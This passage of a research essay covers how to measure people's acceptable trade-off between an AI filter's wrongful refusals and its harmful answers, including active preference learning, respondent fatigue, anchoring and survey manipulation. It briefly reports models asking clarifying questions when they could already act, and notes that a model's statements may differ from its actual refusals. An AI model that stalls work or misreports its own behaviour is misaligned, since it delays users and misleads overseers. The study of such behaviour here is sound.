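Other researchers train the language model itself to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues took complete film profiles and removed one detail at a time, starting with the most specific. They then trained a model to ask for the missing details in reverse order, so it asks about genres before particular directors. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses expected information gain as a reward during training. Both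 approaches depend on how realistic the simulated respondents are, because the model learns which questions work on them.

More recent models have a different weakness. They often ask when they don't need to. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or choosing an apartment for a group. In half, something was missing or in conflict, and the model had to ask or propose a change. In the other half, it could act immediately, for instance because the same apartment was best whatever the missing preference was. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 93% of tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors were failures to act when it already could. Precise instructions about the form of the response greatly reduced these errors, so the prompts caused part of the problem.

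Maximising information gain can lead to the same mistake, because the measure includes information that doesn't affect any decision. If a developer is choosing between filters that cause 10 and 30 wrongful refusals per harmful answer prevented, a person with a threshold of 128 would choose the same filter as a person with a threshold of 256. Once a person's threshold is almost certainly above 30, further questions can't change their choice of filter.

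### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers already collect human choices on a large scale to train language models. In the standard method, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to produce a single score, then learns to give preferred responses higher scores. It assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

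Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the main language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons.

The formula is the same response curve, with the difference between two scores in place of the distance from a threshold. The most informative comparisons are therefore between responses with close scores. But if the two responses are nearly identical, a choice between them reveals almost nothing, even though each has a 50% chance of being preferred.

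Suppose a response's score is the sum of its caution and its helpfulness, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The current estimate of each weight is 1, with a variance of 1. Stanford's course measures the value of a comparison as log(1 + p(1 − p)v), where v is the current variance of the difference between the two scores. In this example, v is the squared difference in caution plus the squared difference in helpfulness.

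| Response A compared with response B | P(A preferred) | Value of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more cautious, 0.1 less helpful | 50% | 0.005 |
| 2 more cautious, 2 less helpful | 50% | 1.10 |
| 2 more cautious, 2 more helpful | 98% | 0.13 |

The best comparison is between responses that differ a lot in both qualities but are about equally good overall. Like a question at a value threshold, it forces the respondent to trade one value against the other. Once the person has answered it, its score falls from 1.10 to 0.51, so varied questions score higher than repeats.

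### Do active comparisons beat random ones?

The evidence is mixed. According to Stanford's course, well-chosen comparisons can cut the cost of human labels by 80%, and the gains should be largest when the budget is below 10,000 comparisons, the requests are diverse and there are many candidate pairs.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied Fisher information to the final layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum. Their selection rule favours responses that cover a wide range of features and differ moderately in score. It performed well against other selection methods on several language models and data sets. Efficiency improved further when the comparisons included pairs of responses to different requests, not only pairs responding to the same request.

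*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models by having them pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 requests. The models had been trained on batches of 50 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set. The new method for choosing comparisons improved on the older ones, but its advantage was smaller over D-optimal design, the approach behind the table above, than over some others. Two other reward models scored the responses, so the test did not check whether people would have preferred them.

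*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where a language model generates new responses throughout training and learns from comparisons between them. The active method picked requests where the model was uncertain, then filtered the response pairs by the difference in their scores. The paper suggests this gave little or no benefit because the model's own responses already provided a rich set of comparisons, and because the model had learned so much beforehand that the exact choice of comparisons mattered little. The study tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models or better selection rules might give a different result.

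As with a single threshold, adaptive questioning probably saves more questions when more of the random ones would be uninformative. Two responses from the same model are often similar in quality, so a random pair may already be a fairly close comparison. In a large pool of responses from many sources, more pairs have an obvious winner, so avoiding them saves more questions. Adaptive questions can also lose their advantage when the assumed model of the person is wrong, as in the simulations of moral preferences.

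Some methods described as data selection would not reduce the number of questions asked. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps 10% of the comparisons in existing data sets. This can shorten training, but people or AI systems have already picked the better response in every comparison, including the discarded ones.

### Accuracy on ordinary requests and accuracy at the threshold

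Most of these studies measure performance across many kinds of requests. On RewardBench, a common test, accuracy is the share of cases in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. A reward model can do well on such tests by recognising correct and clearly written answers, without learning how many wrongful refusals people would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

A wrong threshold may have little effect on a filter's overall accuracy. Suppose the filter estimates a probability q that answering a request would cause harm. Blocking many requests with the same q causes (1 − q)/q wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Someone with a threshold of 64 wants to block a request when this ratio is below 64, so when q is above 1/65, or 1.5%. With a threshold of 16, the cut-off would be 1/17, or 5.9%, so the two thresholds lead to different decisions only for requests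 with q between 1.5% and 5.9%.

Suppose the developer uses 16 when the correct value is 64, and 1% of requests have a q between 1.5% and 5.9%. The filter then decides 99% of requests correctly but gets every request in that band wrong, and those are the only requests where the choice between 16 and 64 matters. Out of a million requests, 10,000 fall in the band. If their average q is 3%, using 16 lets through 300 more harmful answers and avoids 9,700 wrongful refusals. That is about 32 refusals avoided per extra harmful answer, half of what a person with a threshold of 64 would require.

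A developer who wants to improve average accuracy therefore needs comparisons that represent ordinary requests, while one who wants to locate a threshold needs questions close to it, even if such requests are rare. Active selection might still help at the threshold even if a study finds that it has no benefit for average performance.

Success also has to be measured differently. At the threshold, a person's answers are split evenly, so the error in the estimated threshold, measured in doublings, is more meaningful than the share of answers predicted correctly.

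### Using a threshold in training

A developer can use a measured threshold as a weight, a constraint or a test. The invented filter settings below, with numbers per million requests, show how the first two differ.

| Setting | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 400 | 1,000 | – |
| Medium | 200 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Strict | 100 | 11,000 | 60 |
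| Very strict | 50 | 21,000 | 200 |

If training uses a threshold of 64 as a weight, it penalises one harmful answer as much as 64 wrongful refusals. The total penalty is 26,600 for the loose setting, 17,800 for medium, 17,400 for strict and 24,200 for very strict, so training would favour the strict setting. *MORAL* (2021) is an early example of combining values by weight. It learned several social norms from demonstrations, kept a probability distribution over their weights, and used people's preferences to adjust the behaviour of a simulated agent in a delivery task and an emergency.

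A single weight sets the same exchange rate at every level, although people may accept fewer extra refusals when a filter is already strict. It also rules out some compromises. Suppose that moving from loose to medium added 60 refusals per harmful answer prevented, and moving from medium to strict added only 20. A weight below about 47 would then lead to the loose setting and a higher one to the strict setting, so no weight would lead to medium. Yet many participants in the war dilemma chose intermediate options, so some people might well prefer medium.

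A constraint can produce such a compromise because it limits one quantity directly. For example, the developer could allow at most 100 harmful answers per million requests and train the system to refuse as little as possible within that limit. A constraint also suits harms for which people accept no trade-off at any number tested. But the threshold alone doesn't determine the limit. The developer also has to find the setting at which preventing one more harmful answer would require more than 64 additional refusals, which is the strict setting in the original table. If a better filter later reduced that number from 200 refusals to 40, a weight of 64 would lead to stricter filtering, but the limit of 100 would stay the same until someone recalculated it.

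The threshold can also be used to test the finished system, however the developer trained it. The tester presents requests with known probabilities of harm, records which ones the system refuses, and fits a response curve to its decisions. If the system's threshold is 16 and people's is 64, the system is too permissive by two doublings. The test should use actual refusals, since a model's statements about what it would do may not match its behaviour. It should also cover different kinds of harm, because a system can match people's threshold for medical questions but not for weapons.

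The human answers used for the test should be separate from those used to set the weight or constraint. Otherwise, an error in the measured threshold would affect both the training and the test, and the system would pass despite the error. Adaptive questioning is useful mainly with people. A model's answers are easy enough to collect that the tester can cover the whole range with a fixed list, which would also reveal any unexpected reversals far from the threshold.

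## What does the questioning cost respondents and researchers?

Adaptive procedures use fewer questions, but they concentrate on the ones people find hardest. If those questions take longer, tire people or make them quit, the reduction in the number of questions overstates the benefit.

### Choices take longer near indifference

People slow down when two options seem about equally good. In *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*, participants made 100 choices between money now and $100 or $10,000 after a delay of one month to 25 years. They took an average of 3.2 seconds for the choices at which they switched from one kind of payment to the other, and 1.4 seconds for the rest. For every delay and amount, the choices at the switch took between about two and three times as long as the others. These averages are rough because some very slow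 answers pushed them up.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found the same pattern in choices about risk, delayed payments and sharing money with a stranger. Response times peaked at each person's estimated point of indifference, whether people had 3 seconds, 10 seconds or unlimited time to choose. When people faced the same choice twice, they were also more likely to reverse a slow decision than a quick one.

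Researchers can partly offset the time that questioning takes by using response times as data. If two respondents both accept 64 wrongful refusals, one after 5 seconds and the other after 10, the slower respondent's threshold is probably closer to 64. In one of Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments, all 61 participants saw the same first gamble, and their response times helped to rank them by loss aversion. Response times also depend on reading speed, distractions and how a person makes decisions, so comparing a respondent's time with their own times on other questions is safer.

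How close someone is to indifference is only part of what makes a choice hard. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), whose data include more than 66,000 decisions, found that people took longer, felt less certain and made more errors when the options differed a lot in their features but little in overall value. Differences in how close people were to indifference did not explain this. The most informative comparisons for training a reward model are of this kind, such as one between a much more cautious response and a much more helpful one.

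### What long series do to answers

Repetition can improve answers at first. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), 308 people each chose from 15 menus of options five times. Significantly more of them chose consistently in the last 15 decisions than in the first 15, although the menus and their order were the same.

People also answer faster with practice, but fatigue may later slow them down. Participants in *Working memory and attention in choice* sped up by 5 milliseconds per trial in the first run of choices and slowed down by 2 milliseconds per trial in the second. The study attributes the first change to learning and the second to fatigue. At the second run's rate, responses would be 80 milliseconds slower after 40 questions, about a tenth of the average response time. According to the OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, the errors in a long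 survey depend on whether learning or fatigue has the larger effect.

In 2018, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues tested how many choices people can manage by asking online participants to complete up to 30 comparisons between profiles with several features. Signs of careless answering increased only slightly. By that standard, 16 questions about refusals would be no problem, and even 40 might be tolerable.

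Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, used a stricter standard by checking how well people's measured preferences predicted their behaviour outside the task, including their credit scores. The predictions were best after as few as seven questions and then got worse, both for choices about delayed payments and choices between products.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to people adapting to the task. They cite an earlier experiment with 144 choices between $20 now and a larger sum later. Because the $20 never changes, participants can learn to ignore it and divide the later sum by the delay. This produces quick, consistent answers, but few people make decisions about savings or debt that way. To observe this adaptation, Li and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of 300 people as they looked up the sums and delays in two sets of 16 choices.

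The two sets of results are compatible, because people can keep paying attention while using a shortcut that only works in the survey. A respondent in the refusal example might decide early that "anything under 50 is fine" and then compare every number with 50. Their answers would look excellent, with a small spread and no contradictions, even if they had picked 50 because the first few numbers were close to it. Adaptive questioning helps by shortening the session, but it also repeats nearly the same question with nearly the same number. Describing a different request each time, with equally serious harms, would make the shortcut less tempting.

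### How people experience adaptive tests

An adaptive exam typically selects questions that the student has an even chance of getting right, so a strong student used to scoring 90% may get half of them wrong. Kimura (2017), in *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives*, reports that many test-takers feel discouraged afterwards, which can reduce their motivation.

On average, adaptive tests seem to have little effect on respondents' anxiety or motivation. Akhtar (2024), in *Assessing Fluid Reasoning with Computerized Adaptive Testing*, combined earlier studies and found no overall difference from fixed tests, though adaptive tests with easier questions did better than fixed ones. Individual studies have had mixed results. In one from 1976, students reported both more motivation and more anxiety with the adaptive version.

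Akhtar also randomly assigned 286 people to an adaptive or a fixed reasoning test. The adaptive test was more precise, and the two groups reported similar experiences. People who took the fixed test believed they had answered more questions correctly, but people who took the adaptive test seemed to put in more effort, judging by their response times.

*Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing* reported similar results. In this study, 1,432 Dutch medical students took both kinds of test. Students who answered a questionnaire found the adaptive test harder, but most said they had persisted and stayed focused. But only 526 of the 1,658 students who received the questionnaire replied, and the most discouraged may have been less likely to do so.

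Discouragement should be less of a problem for value questions, because respondents can't get them wrong. The finding about effort is more likely to apply here. Someone with a threshold of 16 and a small spread already knows their answer to most questions on a fixed list, and may stop reading carefully.

Easier adaptive tests have succeeded, which suggests asking about levels slightly away from the threshold. With a spread of 1, a question one doubling away provides 79% as much information as one at the threshold, so a session would take about 20 ideal questions instead of 16. If a threshold question takes 30 seconds and the easier one takes less than 24, the longer session takes no more time. The researcher should alternate between levels above and below the threshold, because asking on only one side would make the estimate depend heavily on the assumed spread.

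Linacre (1995), in *Computer-adaptive testing*, argues that a few extra questions add little burden and that test designers worry too much about keeping tests short. Linacre is concerned that respondents to an attitude survey never get to express what they love or hate if they only see questions aimed at the middle of the scale. In a study of refusals, respondents might want to say that some harms are never acceptable, but they couldn't do so in a session that only asked about numbers between 8 and 32 refusals.

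### Tiredness, boredom and distress

A tired respondent wants to answer well but can no longer concentrate, so a break should help. Bored respondents have stopped trying, although they could still concentrate, and need a shorter session or a change of subject. Li and colleagues note that people may cope with either state by answering at random or by switching options for variety. Near a threshold, both kinds of answer look like ordinary inconsistency, so the researcher may overestimate the person's spread.

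Even a modest loss of concentration can substantially increase the number of questions needed. If tiredness raised a respondent's spread from 1 to 1.25, reaching a standard error of half a doubling would take 25 ideal questions instead of 16. The extra questions would tire the respondent further.

Burnat simulated tiredness by making the penalty for each adjustment question grow with the number already asked. At the strongest setting, the program asked 70 questions (choices and adjustments combined) instead of 159, and its final recommendations were somewhat worse. The simulated people answered as accurately at the end as at the beginning, although Burnat acknowledges that tired people may also give less precise answers.

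The questions can also distress respondents, which is a separate problem from fatigue. The fatigue experiments described here used money, products and exam questions, so they cannot show how people feel after repeatedly deciding who should be harmed. Someone who is alert and interested can still find these decisions upsetting, and a break or more variety may not help.

An adaptive procedure could be particularly unpleasant for people who believe that no number of wrongful refusals could justify a harmful answer. Each time they choose "accept", they are shown a larger number, as if the researcher were looking for the point at which they would give in. Offering the option "My answer would be the same at any number" after the second or third acceptance would spare them this and reduce the number of questions. Researchers should describe the subject in advance, let people skip questions and ask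 them afterwards how they felt. Recording where people stop would also help. Tiredness builds up gradually, so if many people leave right after a question about one particular harm, distress is a more likely reason than tiredness.

### Drop-out

Repeated sessions show whether a threshold drifts, but many people do not come back. Keswani and colleagues planned five sessions of 60 kidney choices each, with up to three days between sessions, and paid participants $12 an hour. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks.

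| Valid sessions completed | People | Share of the 1,227 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 132 | 11% |
| Four | 186 | 15% |
| Three | 86 | 7% |
| One or two | 823 | 67% |

The figures do not show why people left. They may have been tired, bored, upset or busy. If those who left found the choices more upsetting than those who stayed, the results under-represent people who find such choices upsetting, and asking the remaining respondents more questions would not correct this.

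Drop-out also makes complete records expensive. At 20 seconds per choice, each session would cost $4, or $20 for someone who completed all five. But the researchers also paid people who left early. If all 1,227 people finished at least one session, they completed at least 2,485 sessions in total, at a cost of about $9,900, or $75 for each person with a complete record. Counting everyone with at least three valid sessions lowers the cost to about $25 per person.

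Adaptive questioning could make each session much shorter. Four threshold questions would take a minute or two, compared with 20 minutes for 60 choices. But respondents would still have to remember to return, and they might not bother if a session pays only a few cents. Researchers could offer a bonus for completing the whole series.

### Choosing or adjusting

In *How much harder are indifference adjustments?* (2025), Haidinger, Burnat and colleagues compared choosing between two options with adjusting one until it is exactly as good as the other. The 83 roofing professionals in their experiment needed only about 15% more time and mental effort to make an adjustment than to make a choice.

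If a choice about refusals takes 20 seconds, an adjustment would then take 23. For someone with a spread of 1, the adjustment gives more information per second than an ideally placed choice if its random error has a standard deviation below about 1.9 doublings. This margin is generous, since an error of 1.9 doublings is a factor of nearly four.

*Reducing Sample Size Requirements by Extending Discrete Choice Experiments to Indifference Elicitation* estimates that asking for points of indifference could cut the necessary sample size about tenfold. Combined with the 15% figure, this would reduce total questioning time by almost 90%. But the estimate comes from simulated answers, and real people may make larger errors. The 15% figure may also not apply to wrongful refusals, because most people have never had to put a number on them. The savings would be worthless if adjusted numbers are consistently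 too high, as they may have been in the cancer surveys.

### A budget for one threshold

For a respondent with a spread of 1, the ideal adaptive session has 16 questions and the evenly spread list has 40. Suppose an ordinary question takes 20 seconds and respondents earn $12 an hour, as in the kidney study. Each answer costs 6.7 cents. The table shows how the cost of the adaptive session changes if threshold questions take longer.

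| Session | Seconds per question | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fixed questions | 20 | 13 minutes | $2.67 |
| 16 adaptive questions, equally fast | 20 | 5 minutes | $1.07 |
| 16 adaptive questions, 1.5 times as long | 30 | 8 minutes | $1.60 |
| 16 adaptive questions, 2.3 times as long | 46 | 12 minutes | $2.45 |
| 16 adaptive questions, 2.5 times as long | 50 | 13 minutes | $2.67 |

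Adaptive questioning stops saving time when each question takes 2.5 times as long as a non-adaptive one. The study of delayed payments came close to that point, with a slowdown of 2.3 times. In the comparison of DEEP with price lists, each adaptive choice also took about 2.3 times as long as a row of the list.

The table slightly understates the cost of the fixed list, which includes some slow questions too. About one in eleven of its questions falls at the threshold. If those also took 46 seconds, the fixed list would cost $2.98, and the adaptive session would save 18%.

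However, a procedure that worked at half the maximum efficiency would need 32 questions. At 30 seconds each, the session would cost $3.20, more than the fixed list. The early questions would probably be quicker because they are further from the threshold, but adaptive questioning can easily lose its cost advantage.

Costs that don't depend on the number of questions also reduce the percentage saved. Five minutes of instructions would add $1 to every session. If each threshold question took 30 seconds, the adaptive session would then cost $2.60 and the fixed one $3.67, a saving of 29% instead of 40%.

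A developer may care less about a dollar per person than about the respondent's patience. At 30 seconds a question, measuring thresholds for seven kinds of harm would take 93 minutes with fixed lists and 56 minutes with adaptive sessions. Few people would answer carefully for even 56 minutes. The developer could ask each person about only two or three harms and combine the answers with a statistical model.

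### What the researcher pays

An adaptive study takes more preparation than a fixed list of questions. The researcher has to choose a response curve, a prior, a lapse rate and a stopping rule, then test them on simulated respondents, including some whose answers don't fit the assumptions. They also have to pilot the questions and check that the software works when many people use it at once. A fixed list also needs piloting, especially to find a suitable range, but it can run on any survey platform or on paper.

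Suppose the extra work costs $4,000. If each threshold question takes 30 seconds, adaptive questioning saves $1.07 per person for one threshold, so a study would need 3,750 respondents to recover the money. If each person answered questions about seven kinds of harm, about 540 respondents would be enough. Reusing the software in later studies would lower the number needed further.

Finding value thresholds can avoid much of the preparation that an adaptive exam needs. Nobody knows how hard an exam question is until many people have tried it, so Akhtar had to write 530 questions and give them to 2,247 people before building the adaptive test. In the refusal example, the number of wrongful refusals already determines each question's place on the scale. This advantage disappears if the questions describe different situations, because the researcher then has to find out how each description affects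 people's answers.

Live computation is rarely a problem for a single threshold. To calculate the expected information gain, a program evaluates two possible answers under eleven possible thresholds for each of eleven questions. Any phone can handle these 242 combinations instantly. More complex models require more computation. For each candidate question, Burnat's program simulates 50 answers and checks each against 2,048 possible sets of preferences. This takes about 100,000 simple operations, which is still quick for a modern computer.

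The survey platform can be a bigger obstacle than calculating which question to ask next. Chapman and colleagues ran their DOSE survey through the polling company YouGov, whose platform could not choose questions in real time. So they used simulated answers to work out every possible series of questions in advance and stored them as a tree. After each answer, the platform only had to follow the matching branch.

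Such trees grow quickly because every yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches. A joint tree for all 20 questions would have had over 500,000 routes to its last question. Chapman and colleagues instead built separate trees for the ten questions about risk and the ten about time, each with only 512 such routes. They also chose the questions using a coarser prior, which had 960 combinations of risk aversion, loss aversion and consistency. After the survey, they estimated everyone's preferences again with a finer prior.

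Splitting the tree limited how much the platform could use people's risk answers to choose their time questions. The platform assigned each person to one of ten starting points for the second tree, based on their estimated risk aversion.

To find a single value threshold, a researcher on a similar platform could take the first five questions from a stored tree of only 31 entries and then switch to a staircase. The staircase needs no stored questions and is easy to check by hand, which Linacre considers an important advantage over complicated rules for choosing questions.

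## Can the questions or the answers be manipulated?

Both the researcher and the respondent can influence the result of an adaptive session. The researcher's first number can shift the respondent's threshold, and the respondent's early answers determine the later questions.

### The pull of the first number

Environmental economists encountered this problem in surveys about willingness to pay. In a two-step survey, respondents say whether they would pay, for example, $50 a year to protect a wetland. Those who say yes then see a higher amount, and those who say no see a lower one. This is an adaptive procedure with only two questions. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen showed in 1991 that the second question makes the estimate more precise.

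A follow-up question helps mainly when the first question was badly chosen. Suppose thresholds in a population follow a logistic distribution with a median of 32 wrongful refusals and a spread of one doubling, and each person's threshold stays the same for both questions. A single question about 32 refusals gives 0.25 units of information about the median per person, and a follow-up about 16 or 64 raises this to 0.31. If the researcher starts at 128 instead, the first question gives only 0.10 units, but a follow-up about 32 or 512 raises the total to 0.27.

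The repair can fail if the first amount affects the second answer. Herriges and Shogren modelled this in 1996 by assuming that the first amount pulls the respondent's value toward itself. On the doubling scale, their model becomes

t₂ = (1 − γ)t + γa

Here t is the original threshold, a is the first number asked about, and t₂ is the threshold behind the second answer. The anchoring strength γ runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the person adopts the researcher's number). With γ = 0.3, a person whose threshold is 16 answers the second question as if their threshold were 30 after a first question about 128, or 9 after a first question about 2. In the population above, starting at 128 would raise the share of people willing to accept 32 refusals from 50% to 70%. Herriges and Shogren concluded that anchoring can cancel much of the precision gained from the follow-up question, partly because the researcher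 has to estimate γ from the same answers.

Anchoring can be rational. Someone who has never thought about wrongful refusals may reasonably take 128 as a hint about what filters usually do.

Even a number that carries no information can change people's answers. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. In another experiment, students named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a higher payment kept asking for more than the others did, but everyone asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and colleagues called this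 "coherent arbitrariness" because people's values were sensibly related to each other although the starting point was arbitrary.

The effect varies in strength. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation in 2012 and found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Wrongful refusals have no market price for people to fall back on, so they may be more like the unpleasant noise than a keyboard, but nobody seems to have measured γ for a question like this.

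An anchored respondent can pass all three tests of a value threshold. Their answers are consistent with each other and predict their answers to similar questions. A second session starting from the same number would probably give the same result.

### How an honest respondent can drift

In Herriges and Shogren's model, only the first number shifts a person's answers. If every number shifts them slightly, a longer session could have a larger effect, because an adaptive procedure keeps using numbers near its own estimate.

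Suppose each question moves the respondent's threshold a tenth of the way toward the number in it. The respondent starts with a threshold of 16 and always answers honestly according to their current threshold. The researcher uses a Bayesian procedure with a bell-shaped prior that has a standard deviation of one doubling and is centred on 128, because earlier respondents had thresholds around there. The procedure assumes s = 1 and asks at the mean.

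| Question | Wrongful refusals | Answer | Threshold after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | reject | 20 |
| 2 | 96 | reject | 23 |
| 3 | 76 | reject | 26 |
| 4 | 61 | reject | 28 |
| 5 | 51 | reject | 30 |
| 8 | 32 | reject | 32 |

The estimate and the threshold meet at about 32 refusals, twice the original value. If the prior had been centred on 2 refusals instead, they would have met at about 8. Asking more questions can't reveal the error, because by then the respondent does switch at the reported number.

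Most of the drift happens because the narrow prior keeps the questions on one side of the threshold for so long. With equal starting probabilities from 1 to 1,024, the procedure first asks about 32 refusals, drops to about 6 after the rejection, and then moves back up. These questions pull the threshold in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel and it stays close to 16. Anchoring is therefore another reason to prefer a wide prior, besides the bias that a narrow one causes in the calculation.

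### Steering on purpose

A developer who wants a particular answer can use the same effects deliberately. In the refusal example, a company that has already built a strict filter would like to report a high threshold, and a company whose customers complain about refusals would like a low one.

Changing the range of possible thresholds is one way to manipulate the result. If the range runs from 1 to 1,024 refusals, the first question is asked at 32, the middle on a log scale. If it runs to about a million, the first question is asked at 1,024, and with γ = 0.3 a true threshold of 16 would be measured as 56 instead of 20. A wide range is still a good idea, but the first question doesn't have to be in the middle of it.

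A developer can manipulate the result without influencing the respondent by choosing when to stop. In the four-question Bayesian session described earlier, the estimate fell from 62 refusals after the second answer to 18 after the fourth. A developer who watched the estimate could stop after the second question and report 62, and every recorded answer would be genuine. Across a study, the developer could keep recruiting respondents until the average was the one they wanted.

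The order of topics can also affect answers. A respondent who has just accepted 1,000 refusals to prevent help with a weapon may find 100 refusals modest when asked next about medical advice. Wording can have an even larger effect. In the war dilemma, describing the soldiers as volunteers instead of conscripts tripled the average switching point. In the cancer study, slides that stressed the harms changed some people's answers. Those slides may have corrected a misunderstanding, but a developer could just as easily show slides that stress only one side.

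Developers make some of the most influential choices before asking the first question. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) examines projects that poll people on moral dilemmas and train an AI system on the combined votes. It identifies three choices developers make before anyone votes: which features to put to a vote, who votes, and how to frame the questions.

Each has a counterpart in the refusal example. If the developer leaves out the severity of the harm, respondents have to imagine it, and the result is a single threshold for harms that people would treat very differently. The choice of voters can matter just as much. In the cancer study, the median patient accepted more than three times as many false alarms as the median professional. Neither group is obviously the right one to ask, since patients have more at stake and professionals have seen more colonoscopies.

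Accidental and deliberate steering produce the same data, so the answers alone don't show which occurred. The study's history is better evidence, including whether the developer fixed the range, wording and stopping rule before seeing any answers, how many versions they piloted and dropped, and whether the errors all favor the developer.

### Gaming the sequence for money

Respondents can also manipulate an adaptive session with real payments, because their early answers affect later offers. Someone who pretends to like gambling may get larger sure payments in later questions, because the procedure offers more to people who seem harder to tempt away from the gamble.

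Ray's (2015) thesis, *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*, examines whether manipulation pays. It presents BROAD, an adaptive procedure that chooses questions about gambles to find which of six theories best describes a person. Participants started with $20, and their payment depended on one randomly selected choice.

According to Ray, successful manipulation requires three things. Participants have to believe that their answers affect later questions, work out which false answers would help, and gain enough to make the effort worthwhile. The second is hard. BROAD's first question was a choice between these two gambles:

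- a 90% chance of losing $10 and a 10% chance of winning $10
- a 50% chance of losing $20, a 49% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of winning $50.

The second option has the higher average payoff, at −$7.05 compared with −$8.00 for the first. To decide whether to pick the first anyway, a participant would have to know which questions follow each answer, and which follow those.

Ray calculated how much someone with this knowledge could earn. Ten questions allow 1,024 different series of answers. A simulated participant who cared only about average payoffs, knew the whole tree and chose the best route through it earned 8% more than one who picked the better gamble each time. Average earnings in the experiment were $9.21, so 8% would be about 74 cents.

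That is a small reward for perfect foresight, but a false answer that earns the participant a few cents could still move the estimate a long way. Ray reports that the procedure assigned the wrong theory in 6.6% of cases, some of them due to ordinary sampling error, which suggests that false answers did little damage here. But the procedure only had to choose between six theories, whereas a numerical threshold could be off by a factor of two or more without anyone noticing.

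The thesis also reports a test with real people, 27 of whom received ordinary instructions. Another 30 learned that an algorithm was choosing their questions, and that they could in theory get better gambles later by choosing ones they disliked at first. The informed group earned $9.00 on average and the others $9.44. Most participants said they had not tried to manipulate the procedure, and those who had tried found no effective method.

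The comparison of earnings is weak evidence because the payments varied so much. Their standard deviation was more than $9 in both groups, which gives the difference of 44 cents a standard error of about $2.50. Detecting a gain of 74 cents reliably would take about 2,400 people per group. The participants' own reports are more convincing, and so are their choices and response times. Someone who manipulates early questions and then reverts to their real preferences should appear to switch theories partway through and should think longer at the beginning, but Ray found neither pattern.

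The warning may have changed behaviour in another way. The procedure classified more of the informed participants as maximising their average payoff, and some said that knowing about the algorithm had led them to do so. The overall difference in classifications was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to detect anything but a large difference.

### Making honesty pay

A procedure is incentive compatible if answering truthfully serves the respondent best. DOSE, the adaptive survey method for risk and loss aversion, relied mostly on making manipulation impractical. Its survey was short, did not explain that the questions were adaptive, and capped prizes at $7 in every second question about risk, so that a false answer could not lead to one generous offer after another.

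For higher stakes, DOSE's designers suggest two remedies. In one, the researcher waits until the session ends, then draws the question that determines the payment from all possible questions, including those the participant never saw. If the participant has already answered that question, their earlier answer counts. Otherwise, they answer it then. False answers can't improve the draw, so participants have no reason to give them.

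This remedy also weakens the incentive to answer honestly, because a participant's answers are unlikely to affect their payment. BROAD had 31,626 possible questions, so someone who answered 30 of them would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being paid based on one of those answers. Drawing the payment question from a list of 100 that includes those 30 would raise the chance to 30%, but the researcher would have to fix the list in advance and choose all the adaptive questions from it.

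In the other remedy, the researcher estimates the participant's preferences from their answers, and a program then uses the estimate to make a new choice for them. If they misled the program, it would choose badly for them. Every answer then counts toward the choice, but the remedy works only if the assumed model is right. Suppose a participant dislikes large losses far more than small ones, and the model allows only one level of loss aversion. They might do better by exaggerating their dislike of small losses, so that the program avoids large ones. Participants also have to trust the program.

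Ray proposes making early questions more likely to count, since lying is most profitable there. If all ten questions are equally likely to determine the payment, a false first answer is worthwhile whenever it improves the other nine by an average of more than a ninth of what it costs. If each question is half as likely to count as the one before, the average improvement has to be about as large as the cost. But the last questions, which are often the most informative in an adaptive session, would then have almost no effect on payment.

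DOSE's designers also suggest including manipulation in the Bayesian calculation as a rival theory, much as the procedure for the refusal example could include the possibility that a person has no limit. The researcher then has to specify how a manipulator would answer and will miss anyone who uses a different strategy.

### When the prize is the policy

None of these remedies helps much if the answers determine how an AI system behaves. Wojtowicz (2026) points out that AI systems increasingly take actions that affect many people, who will disagree about what the systems should do. Developers then face a problem of social choice, in which they have to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. A respondent who cares about that decision has a motive to exaggerate.

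Exaggerating is also far easier here than in Ray's experiment. Respondents gain nothing from getting better questions later, so they don't need to predict which question follows which answer. Someone who wants a stricter filter can answer "accept" every time.

One person has little influence. In a survey of 1,000 people with an average threshold of 32 refusals, someone who accepts everything up to 1,024 raises the average by less than half a percent. A campaign group or a company's employees can raise it much more, and they only need to agree to always accept.

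Suppose ten of 100 respondents coordinate in this way, and their real thresholds are 128. If the developer averages thresholds on the doubling scale, their answers raise the result by 21%. If the range extends to a million refusals, they make the result about 2.4 times as high. A wide range protects honest people with unusual views, but it also lets people who exaggerate shift the result more.

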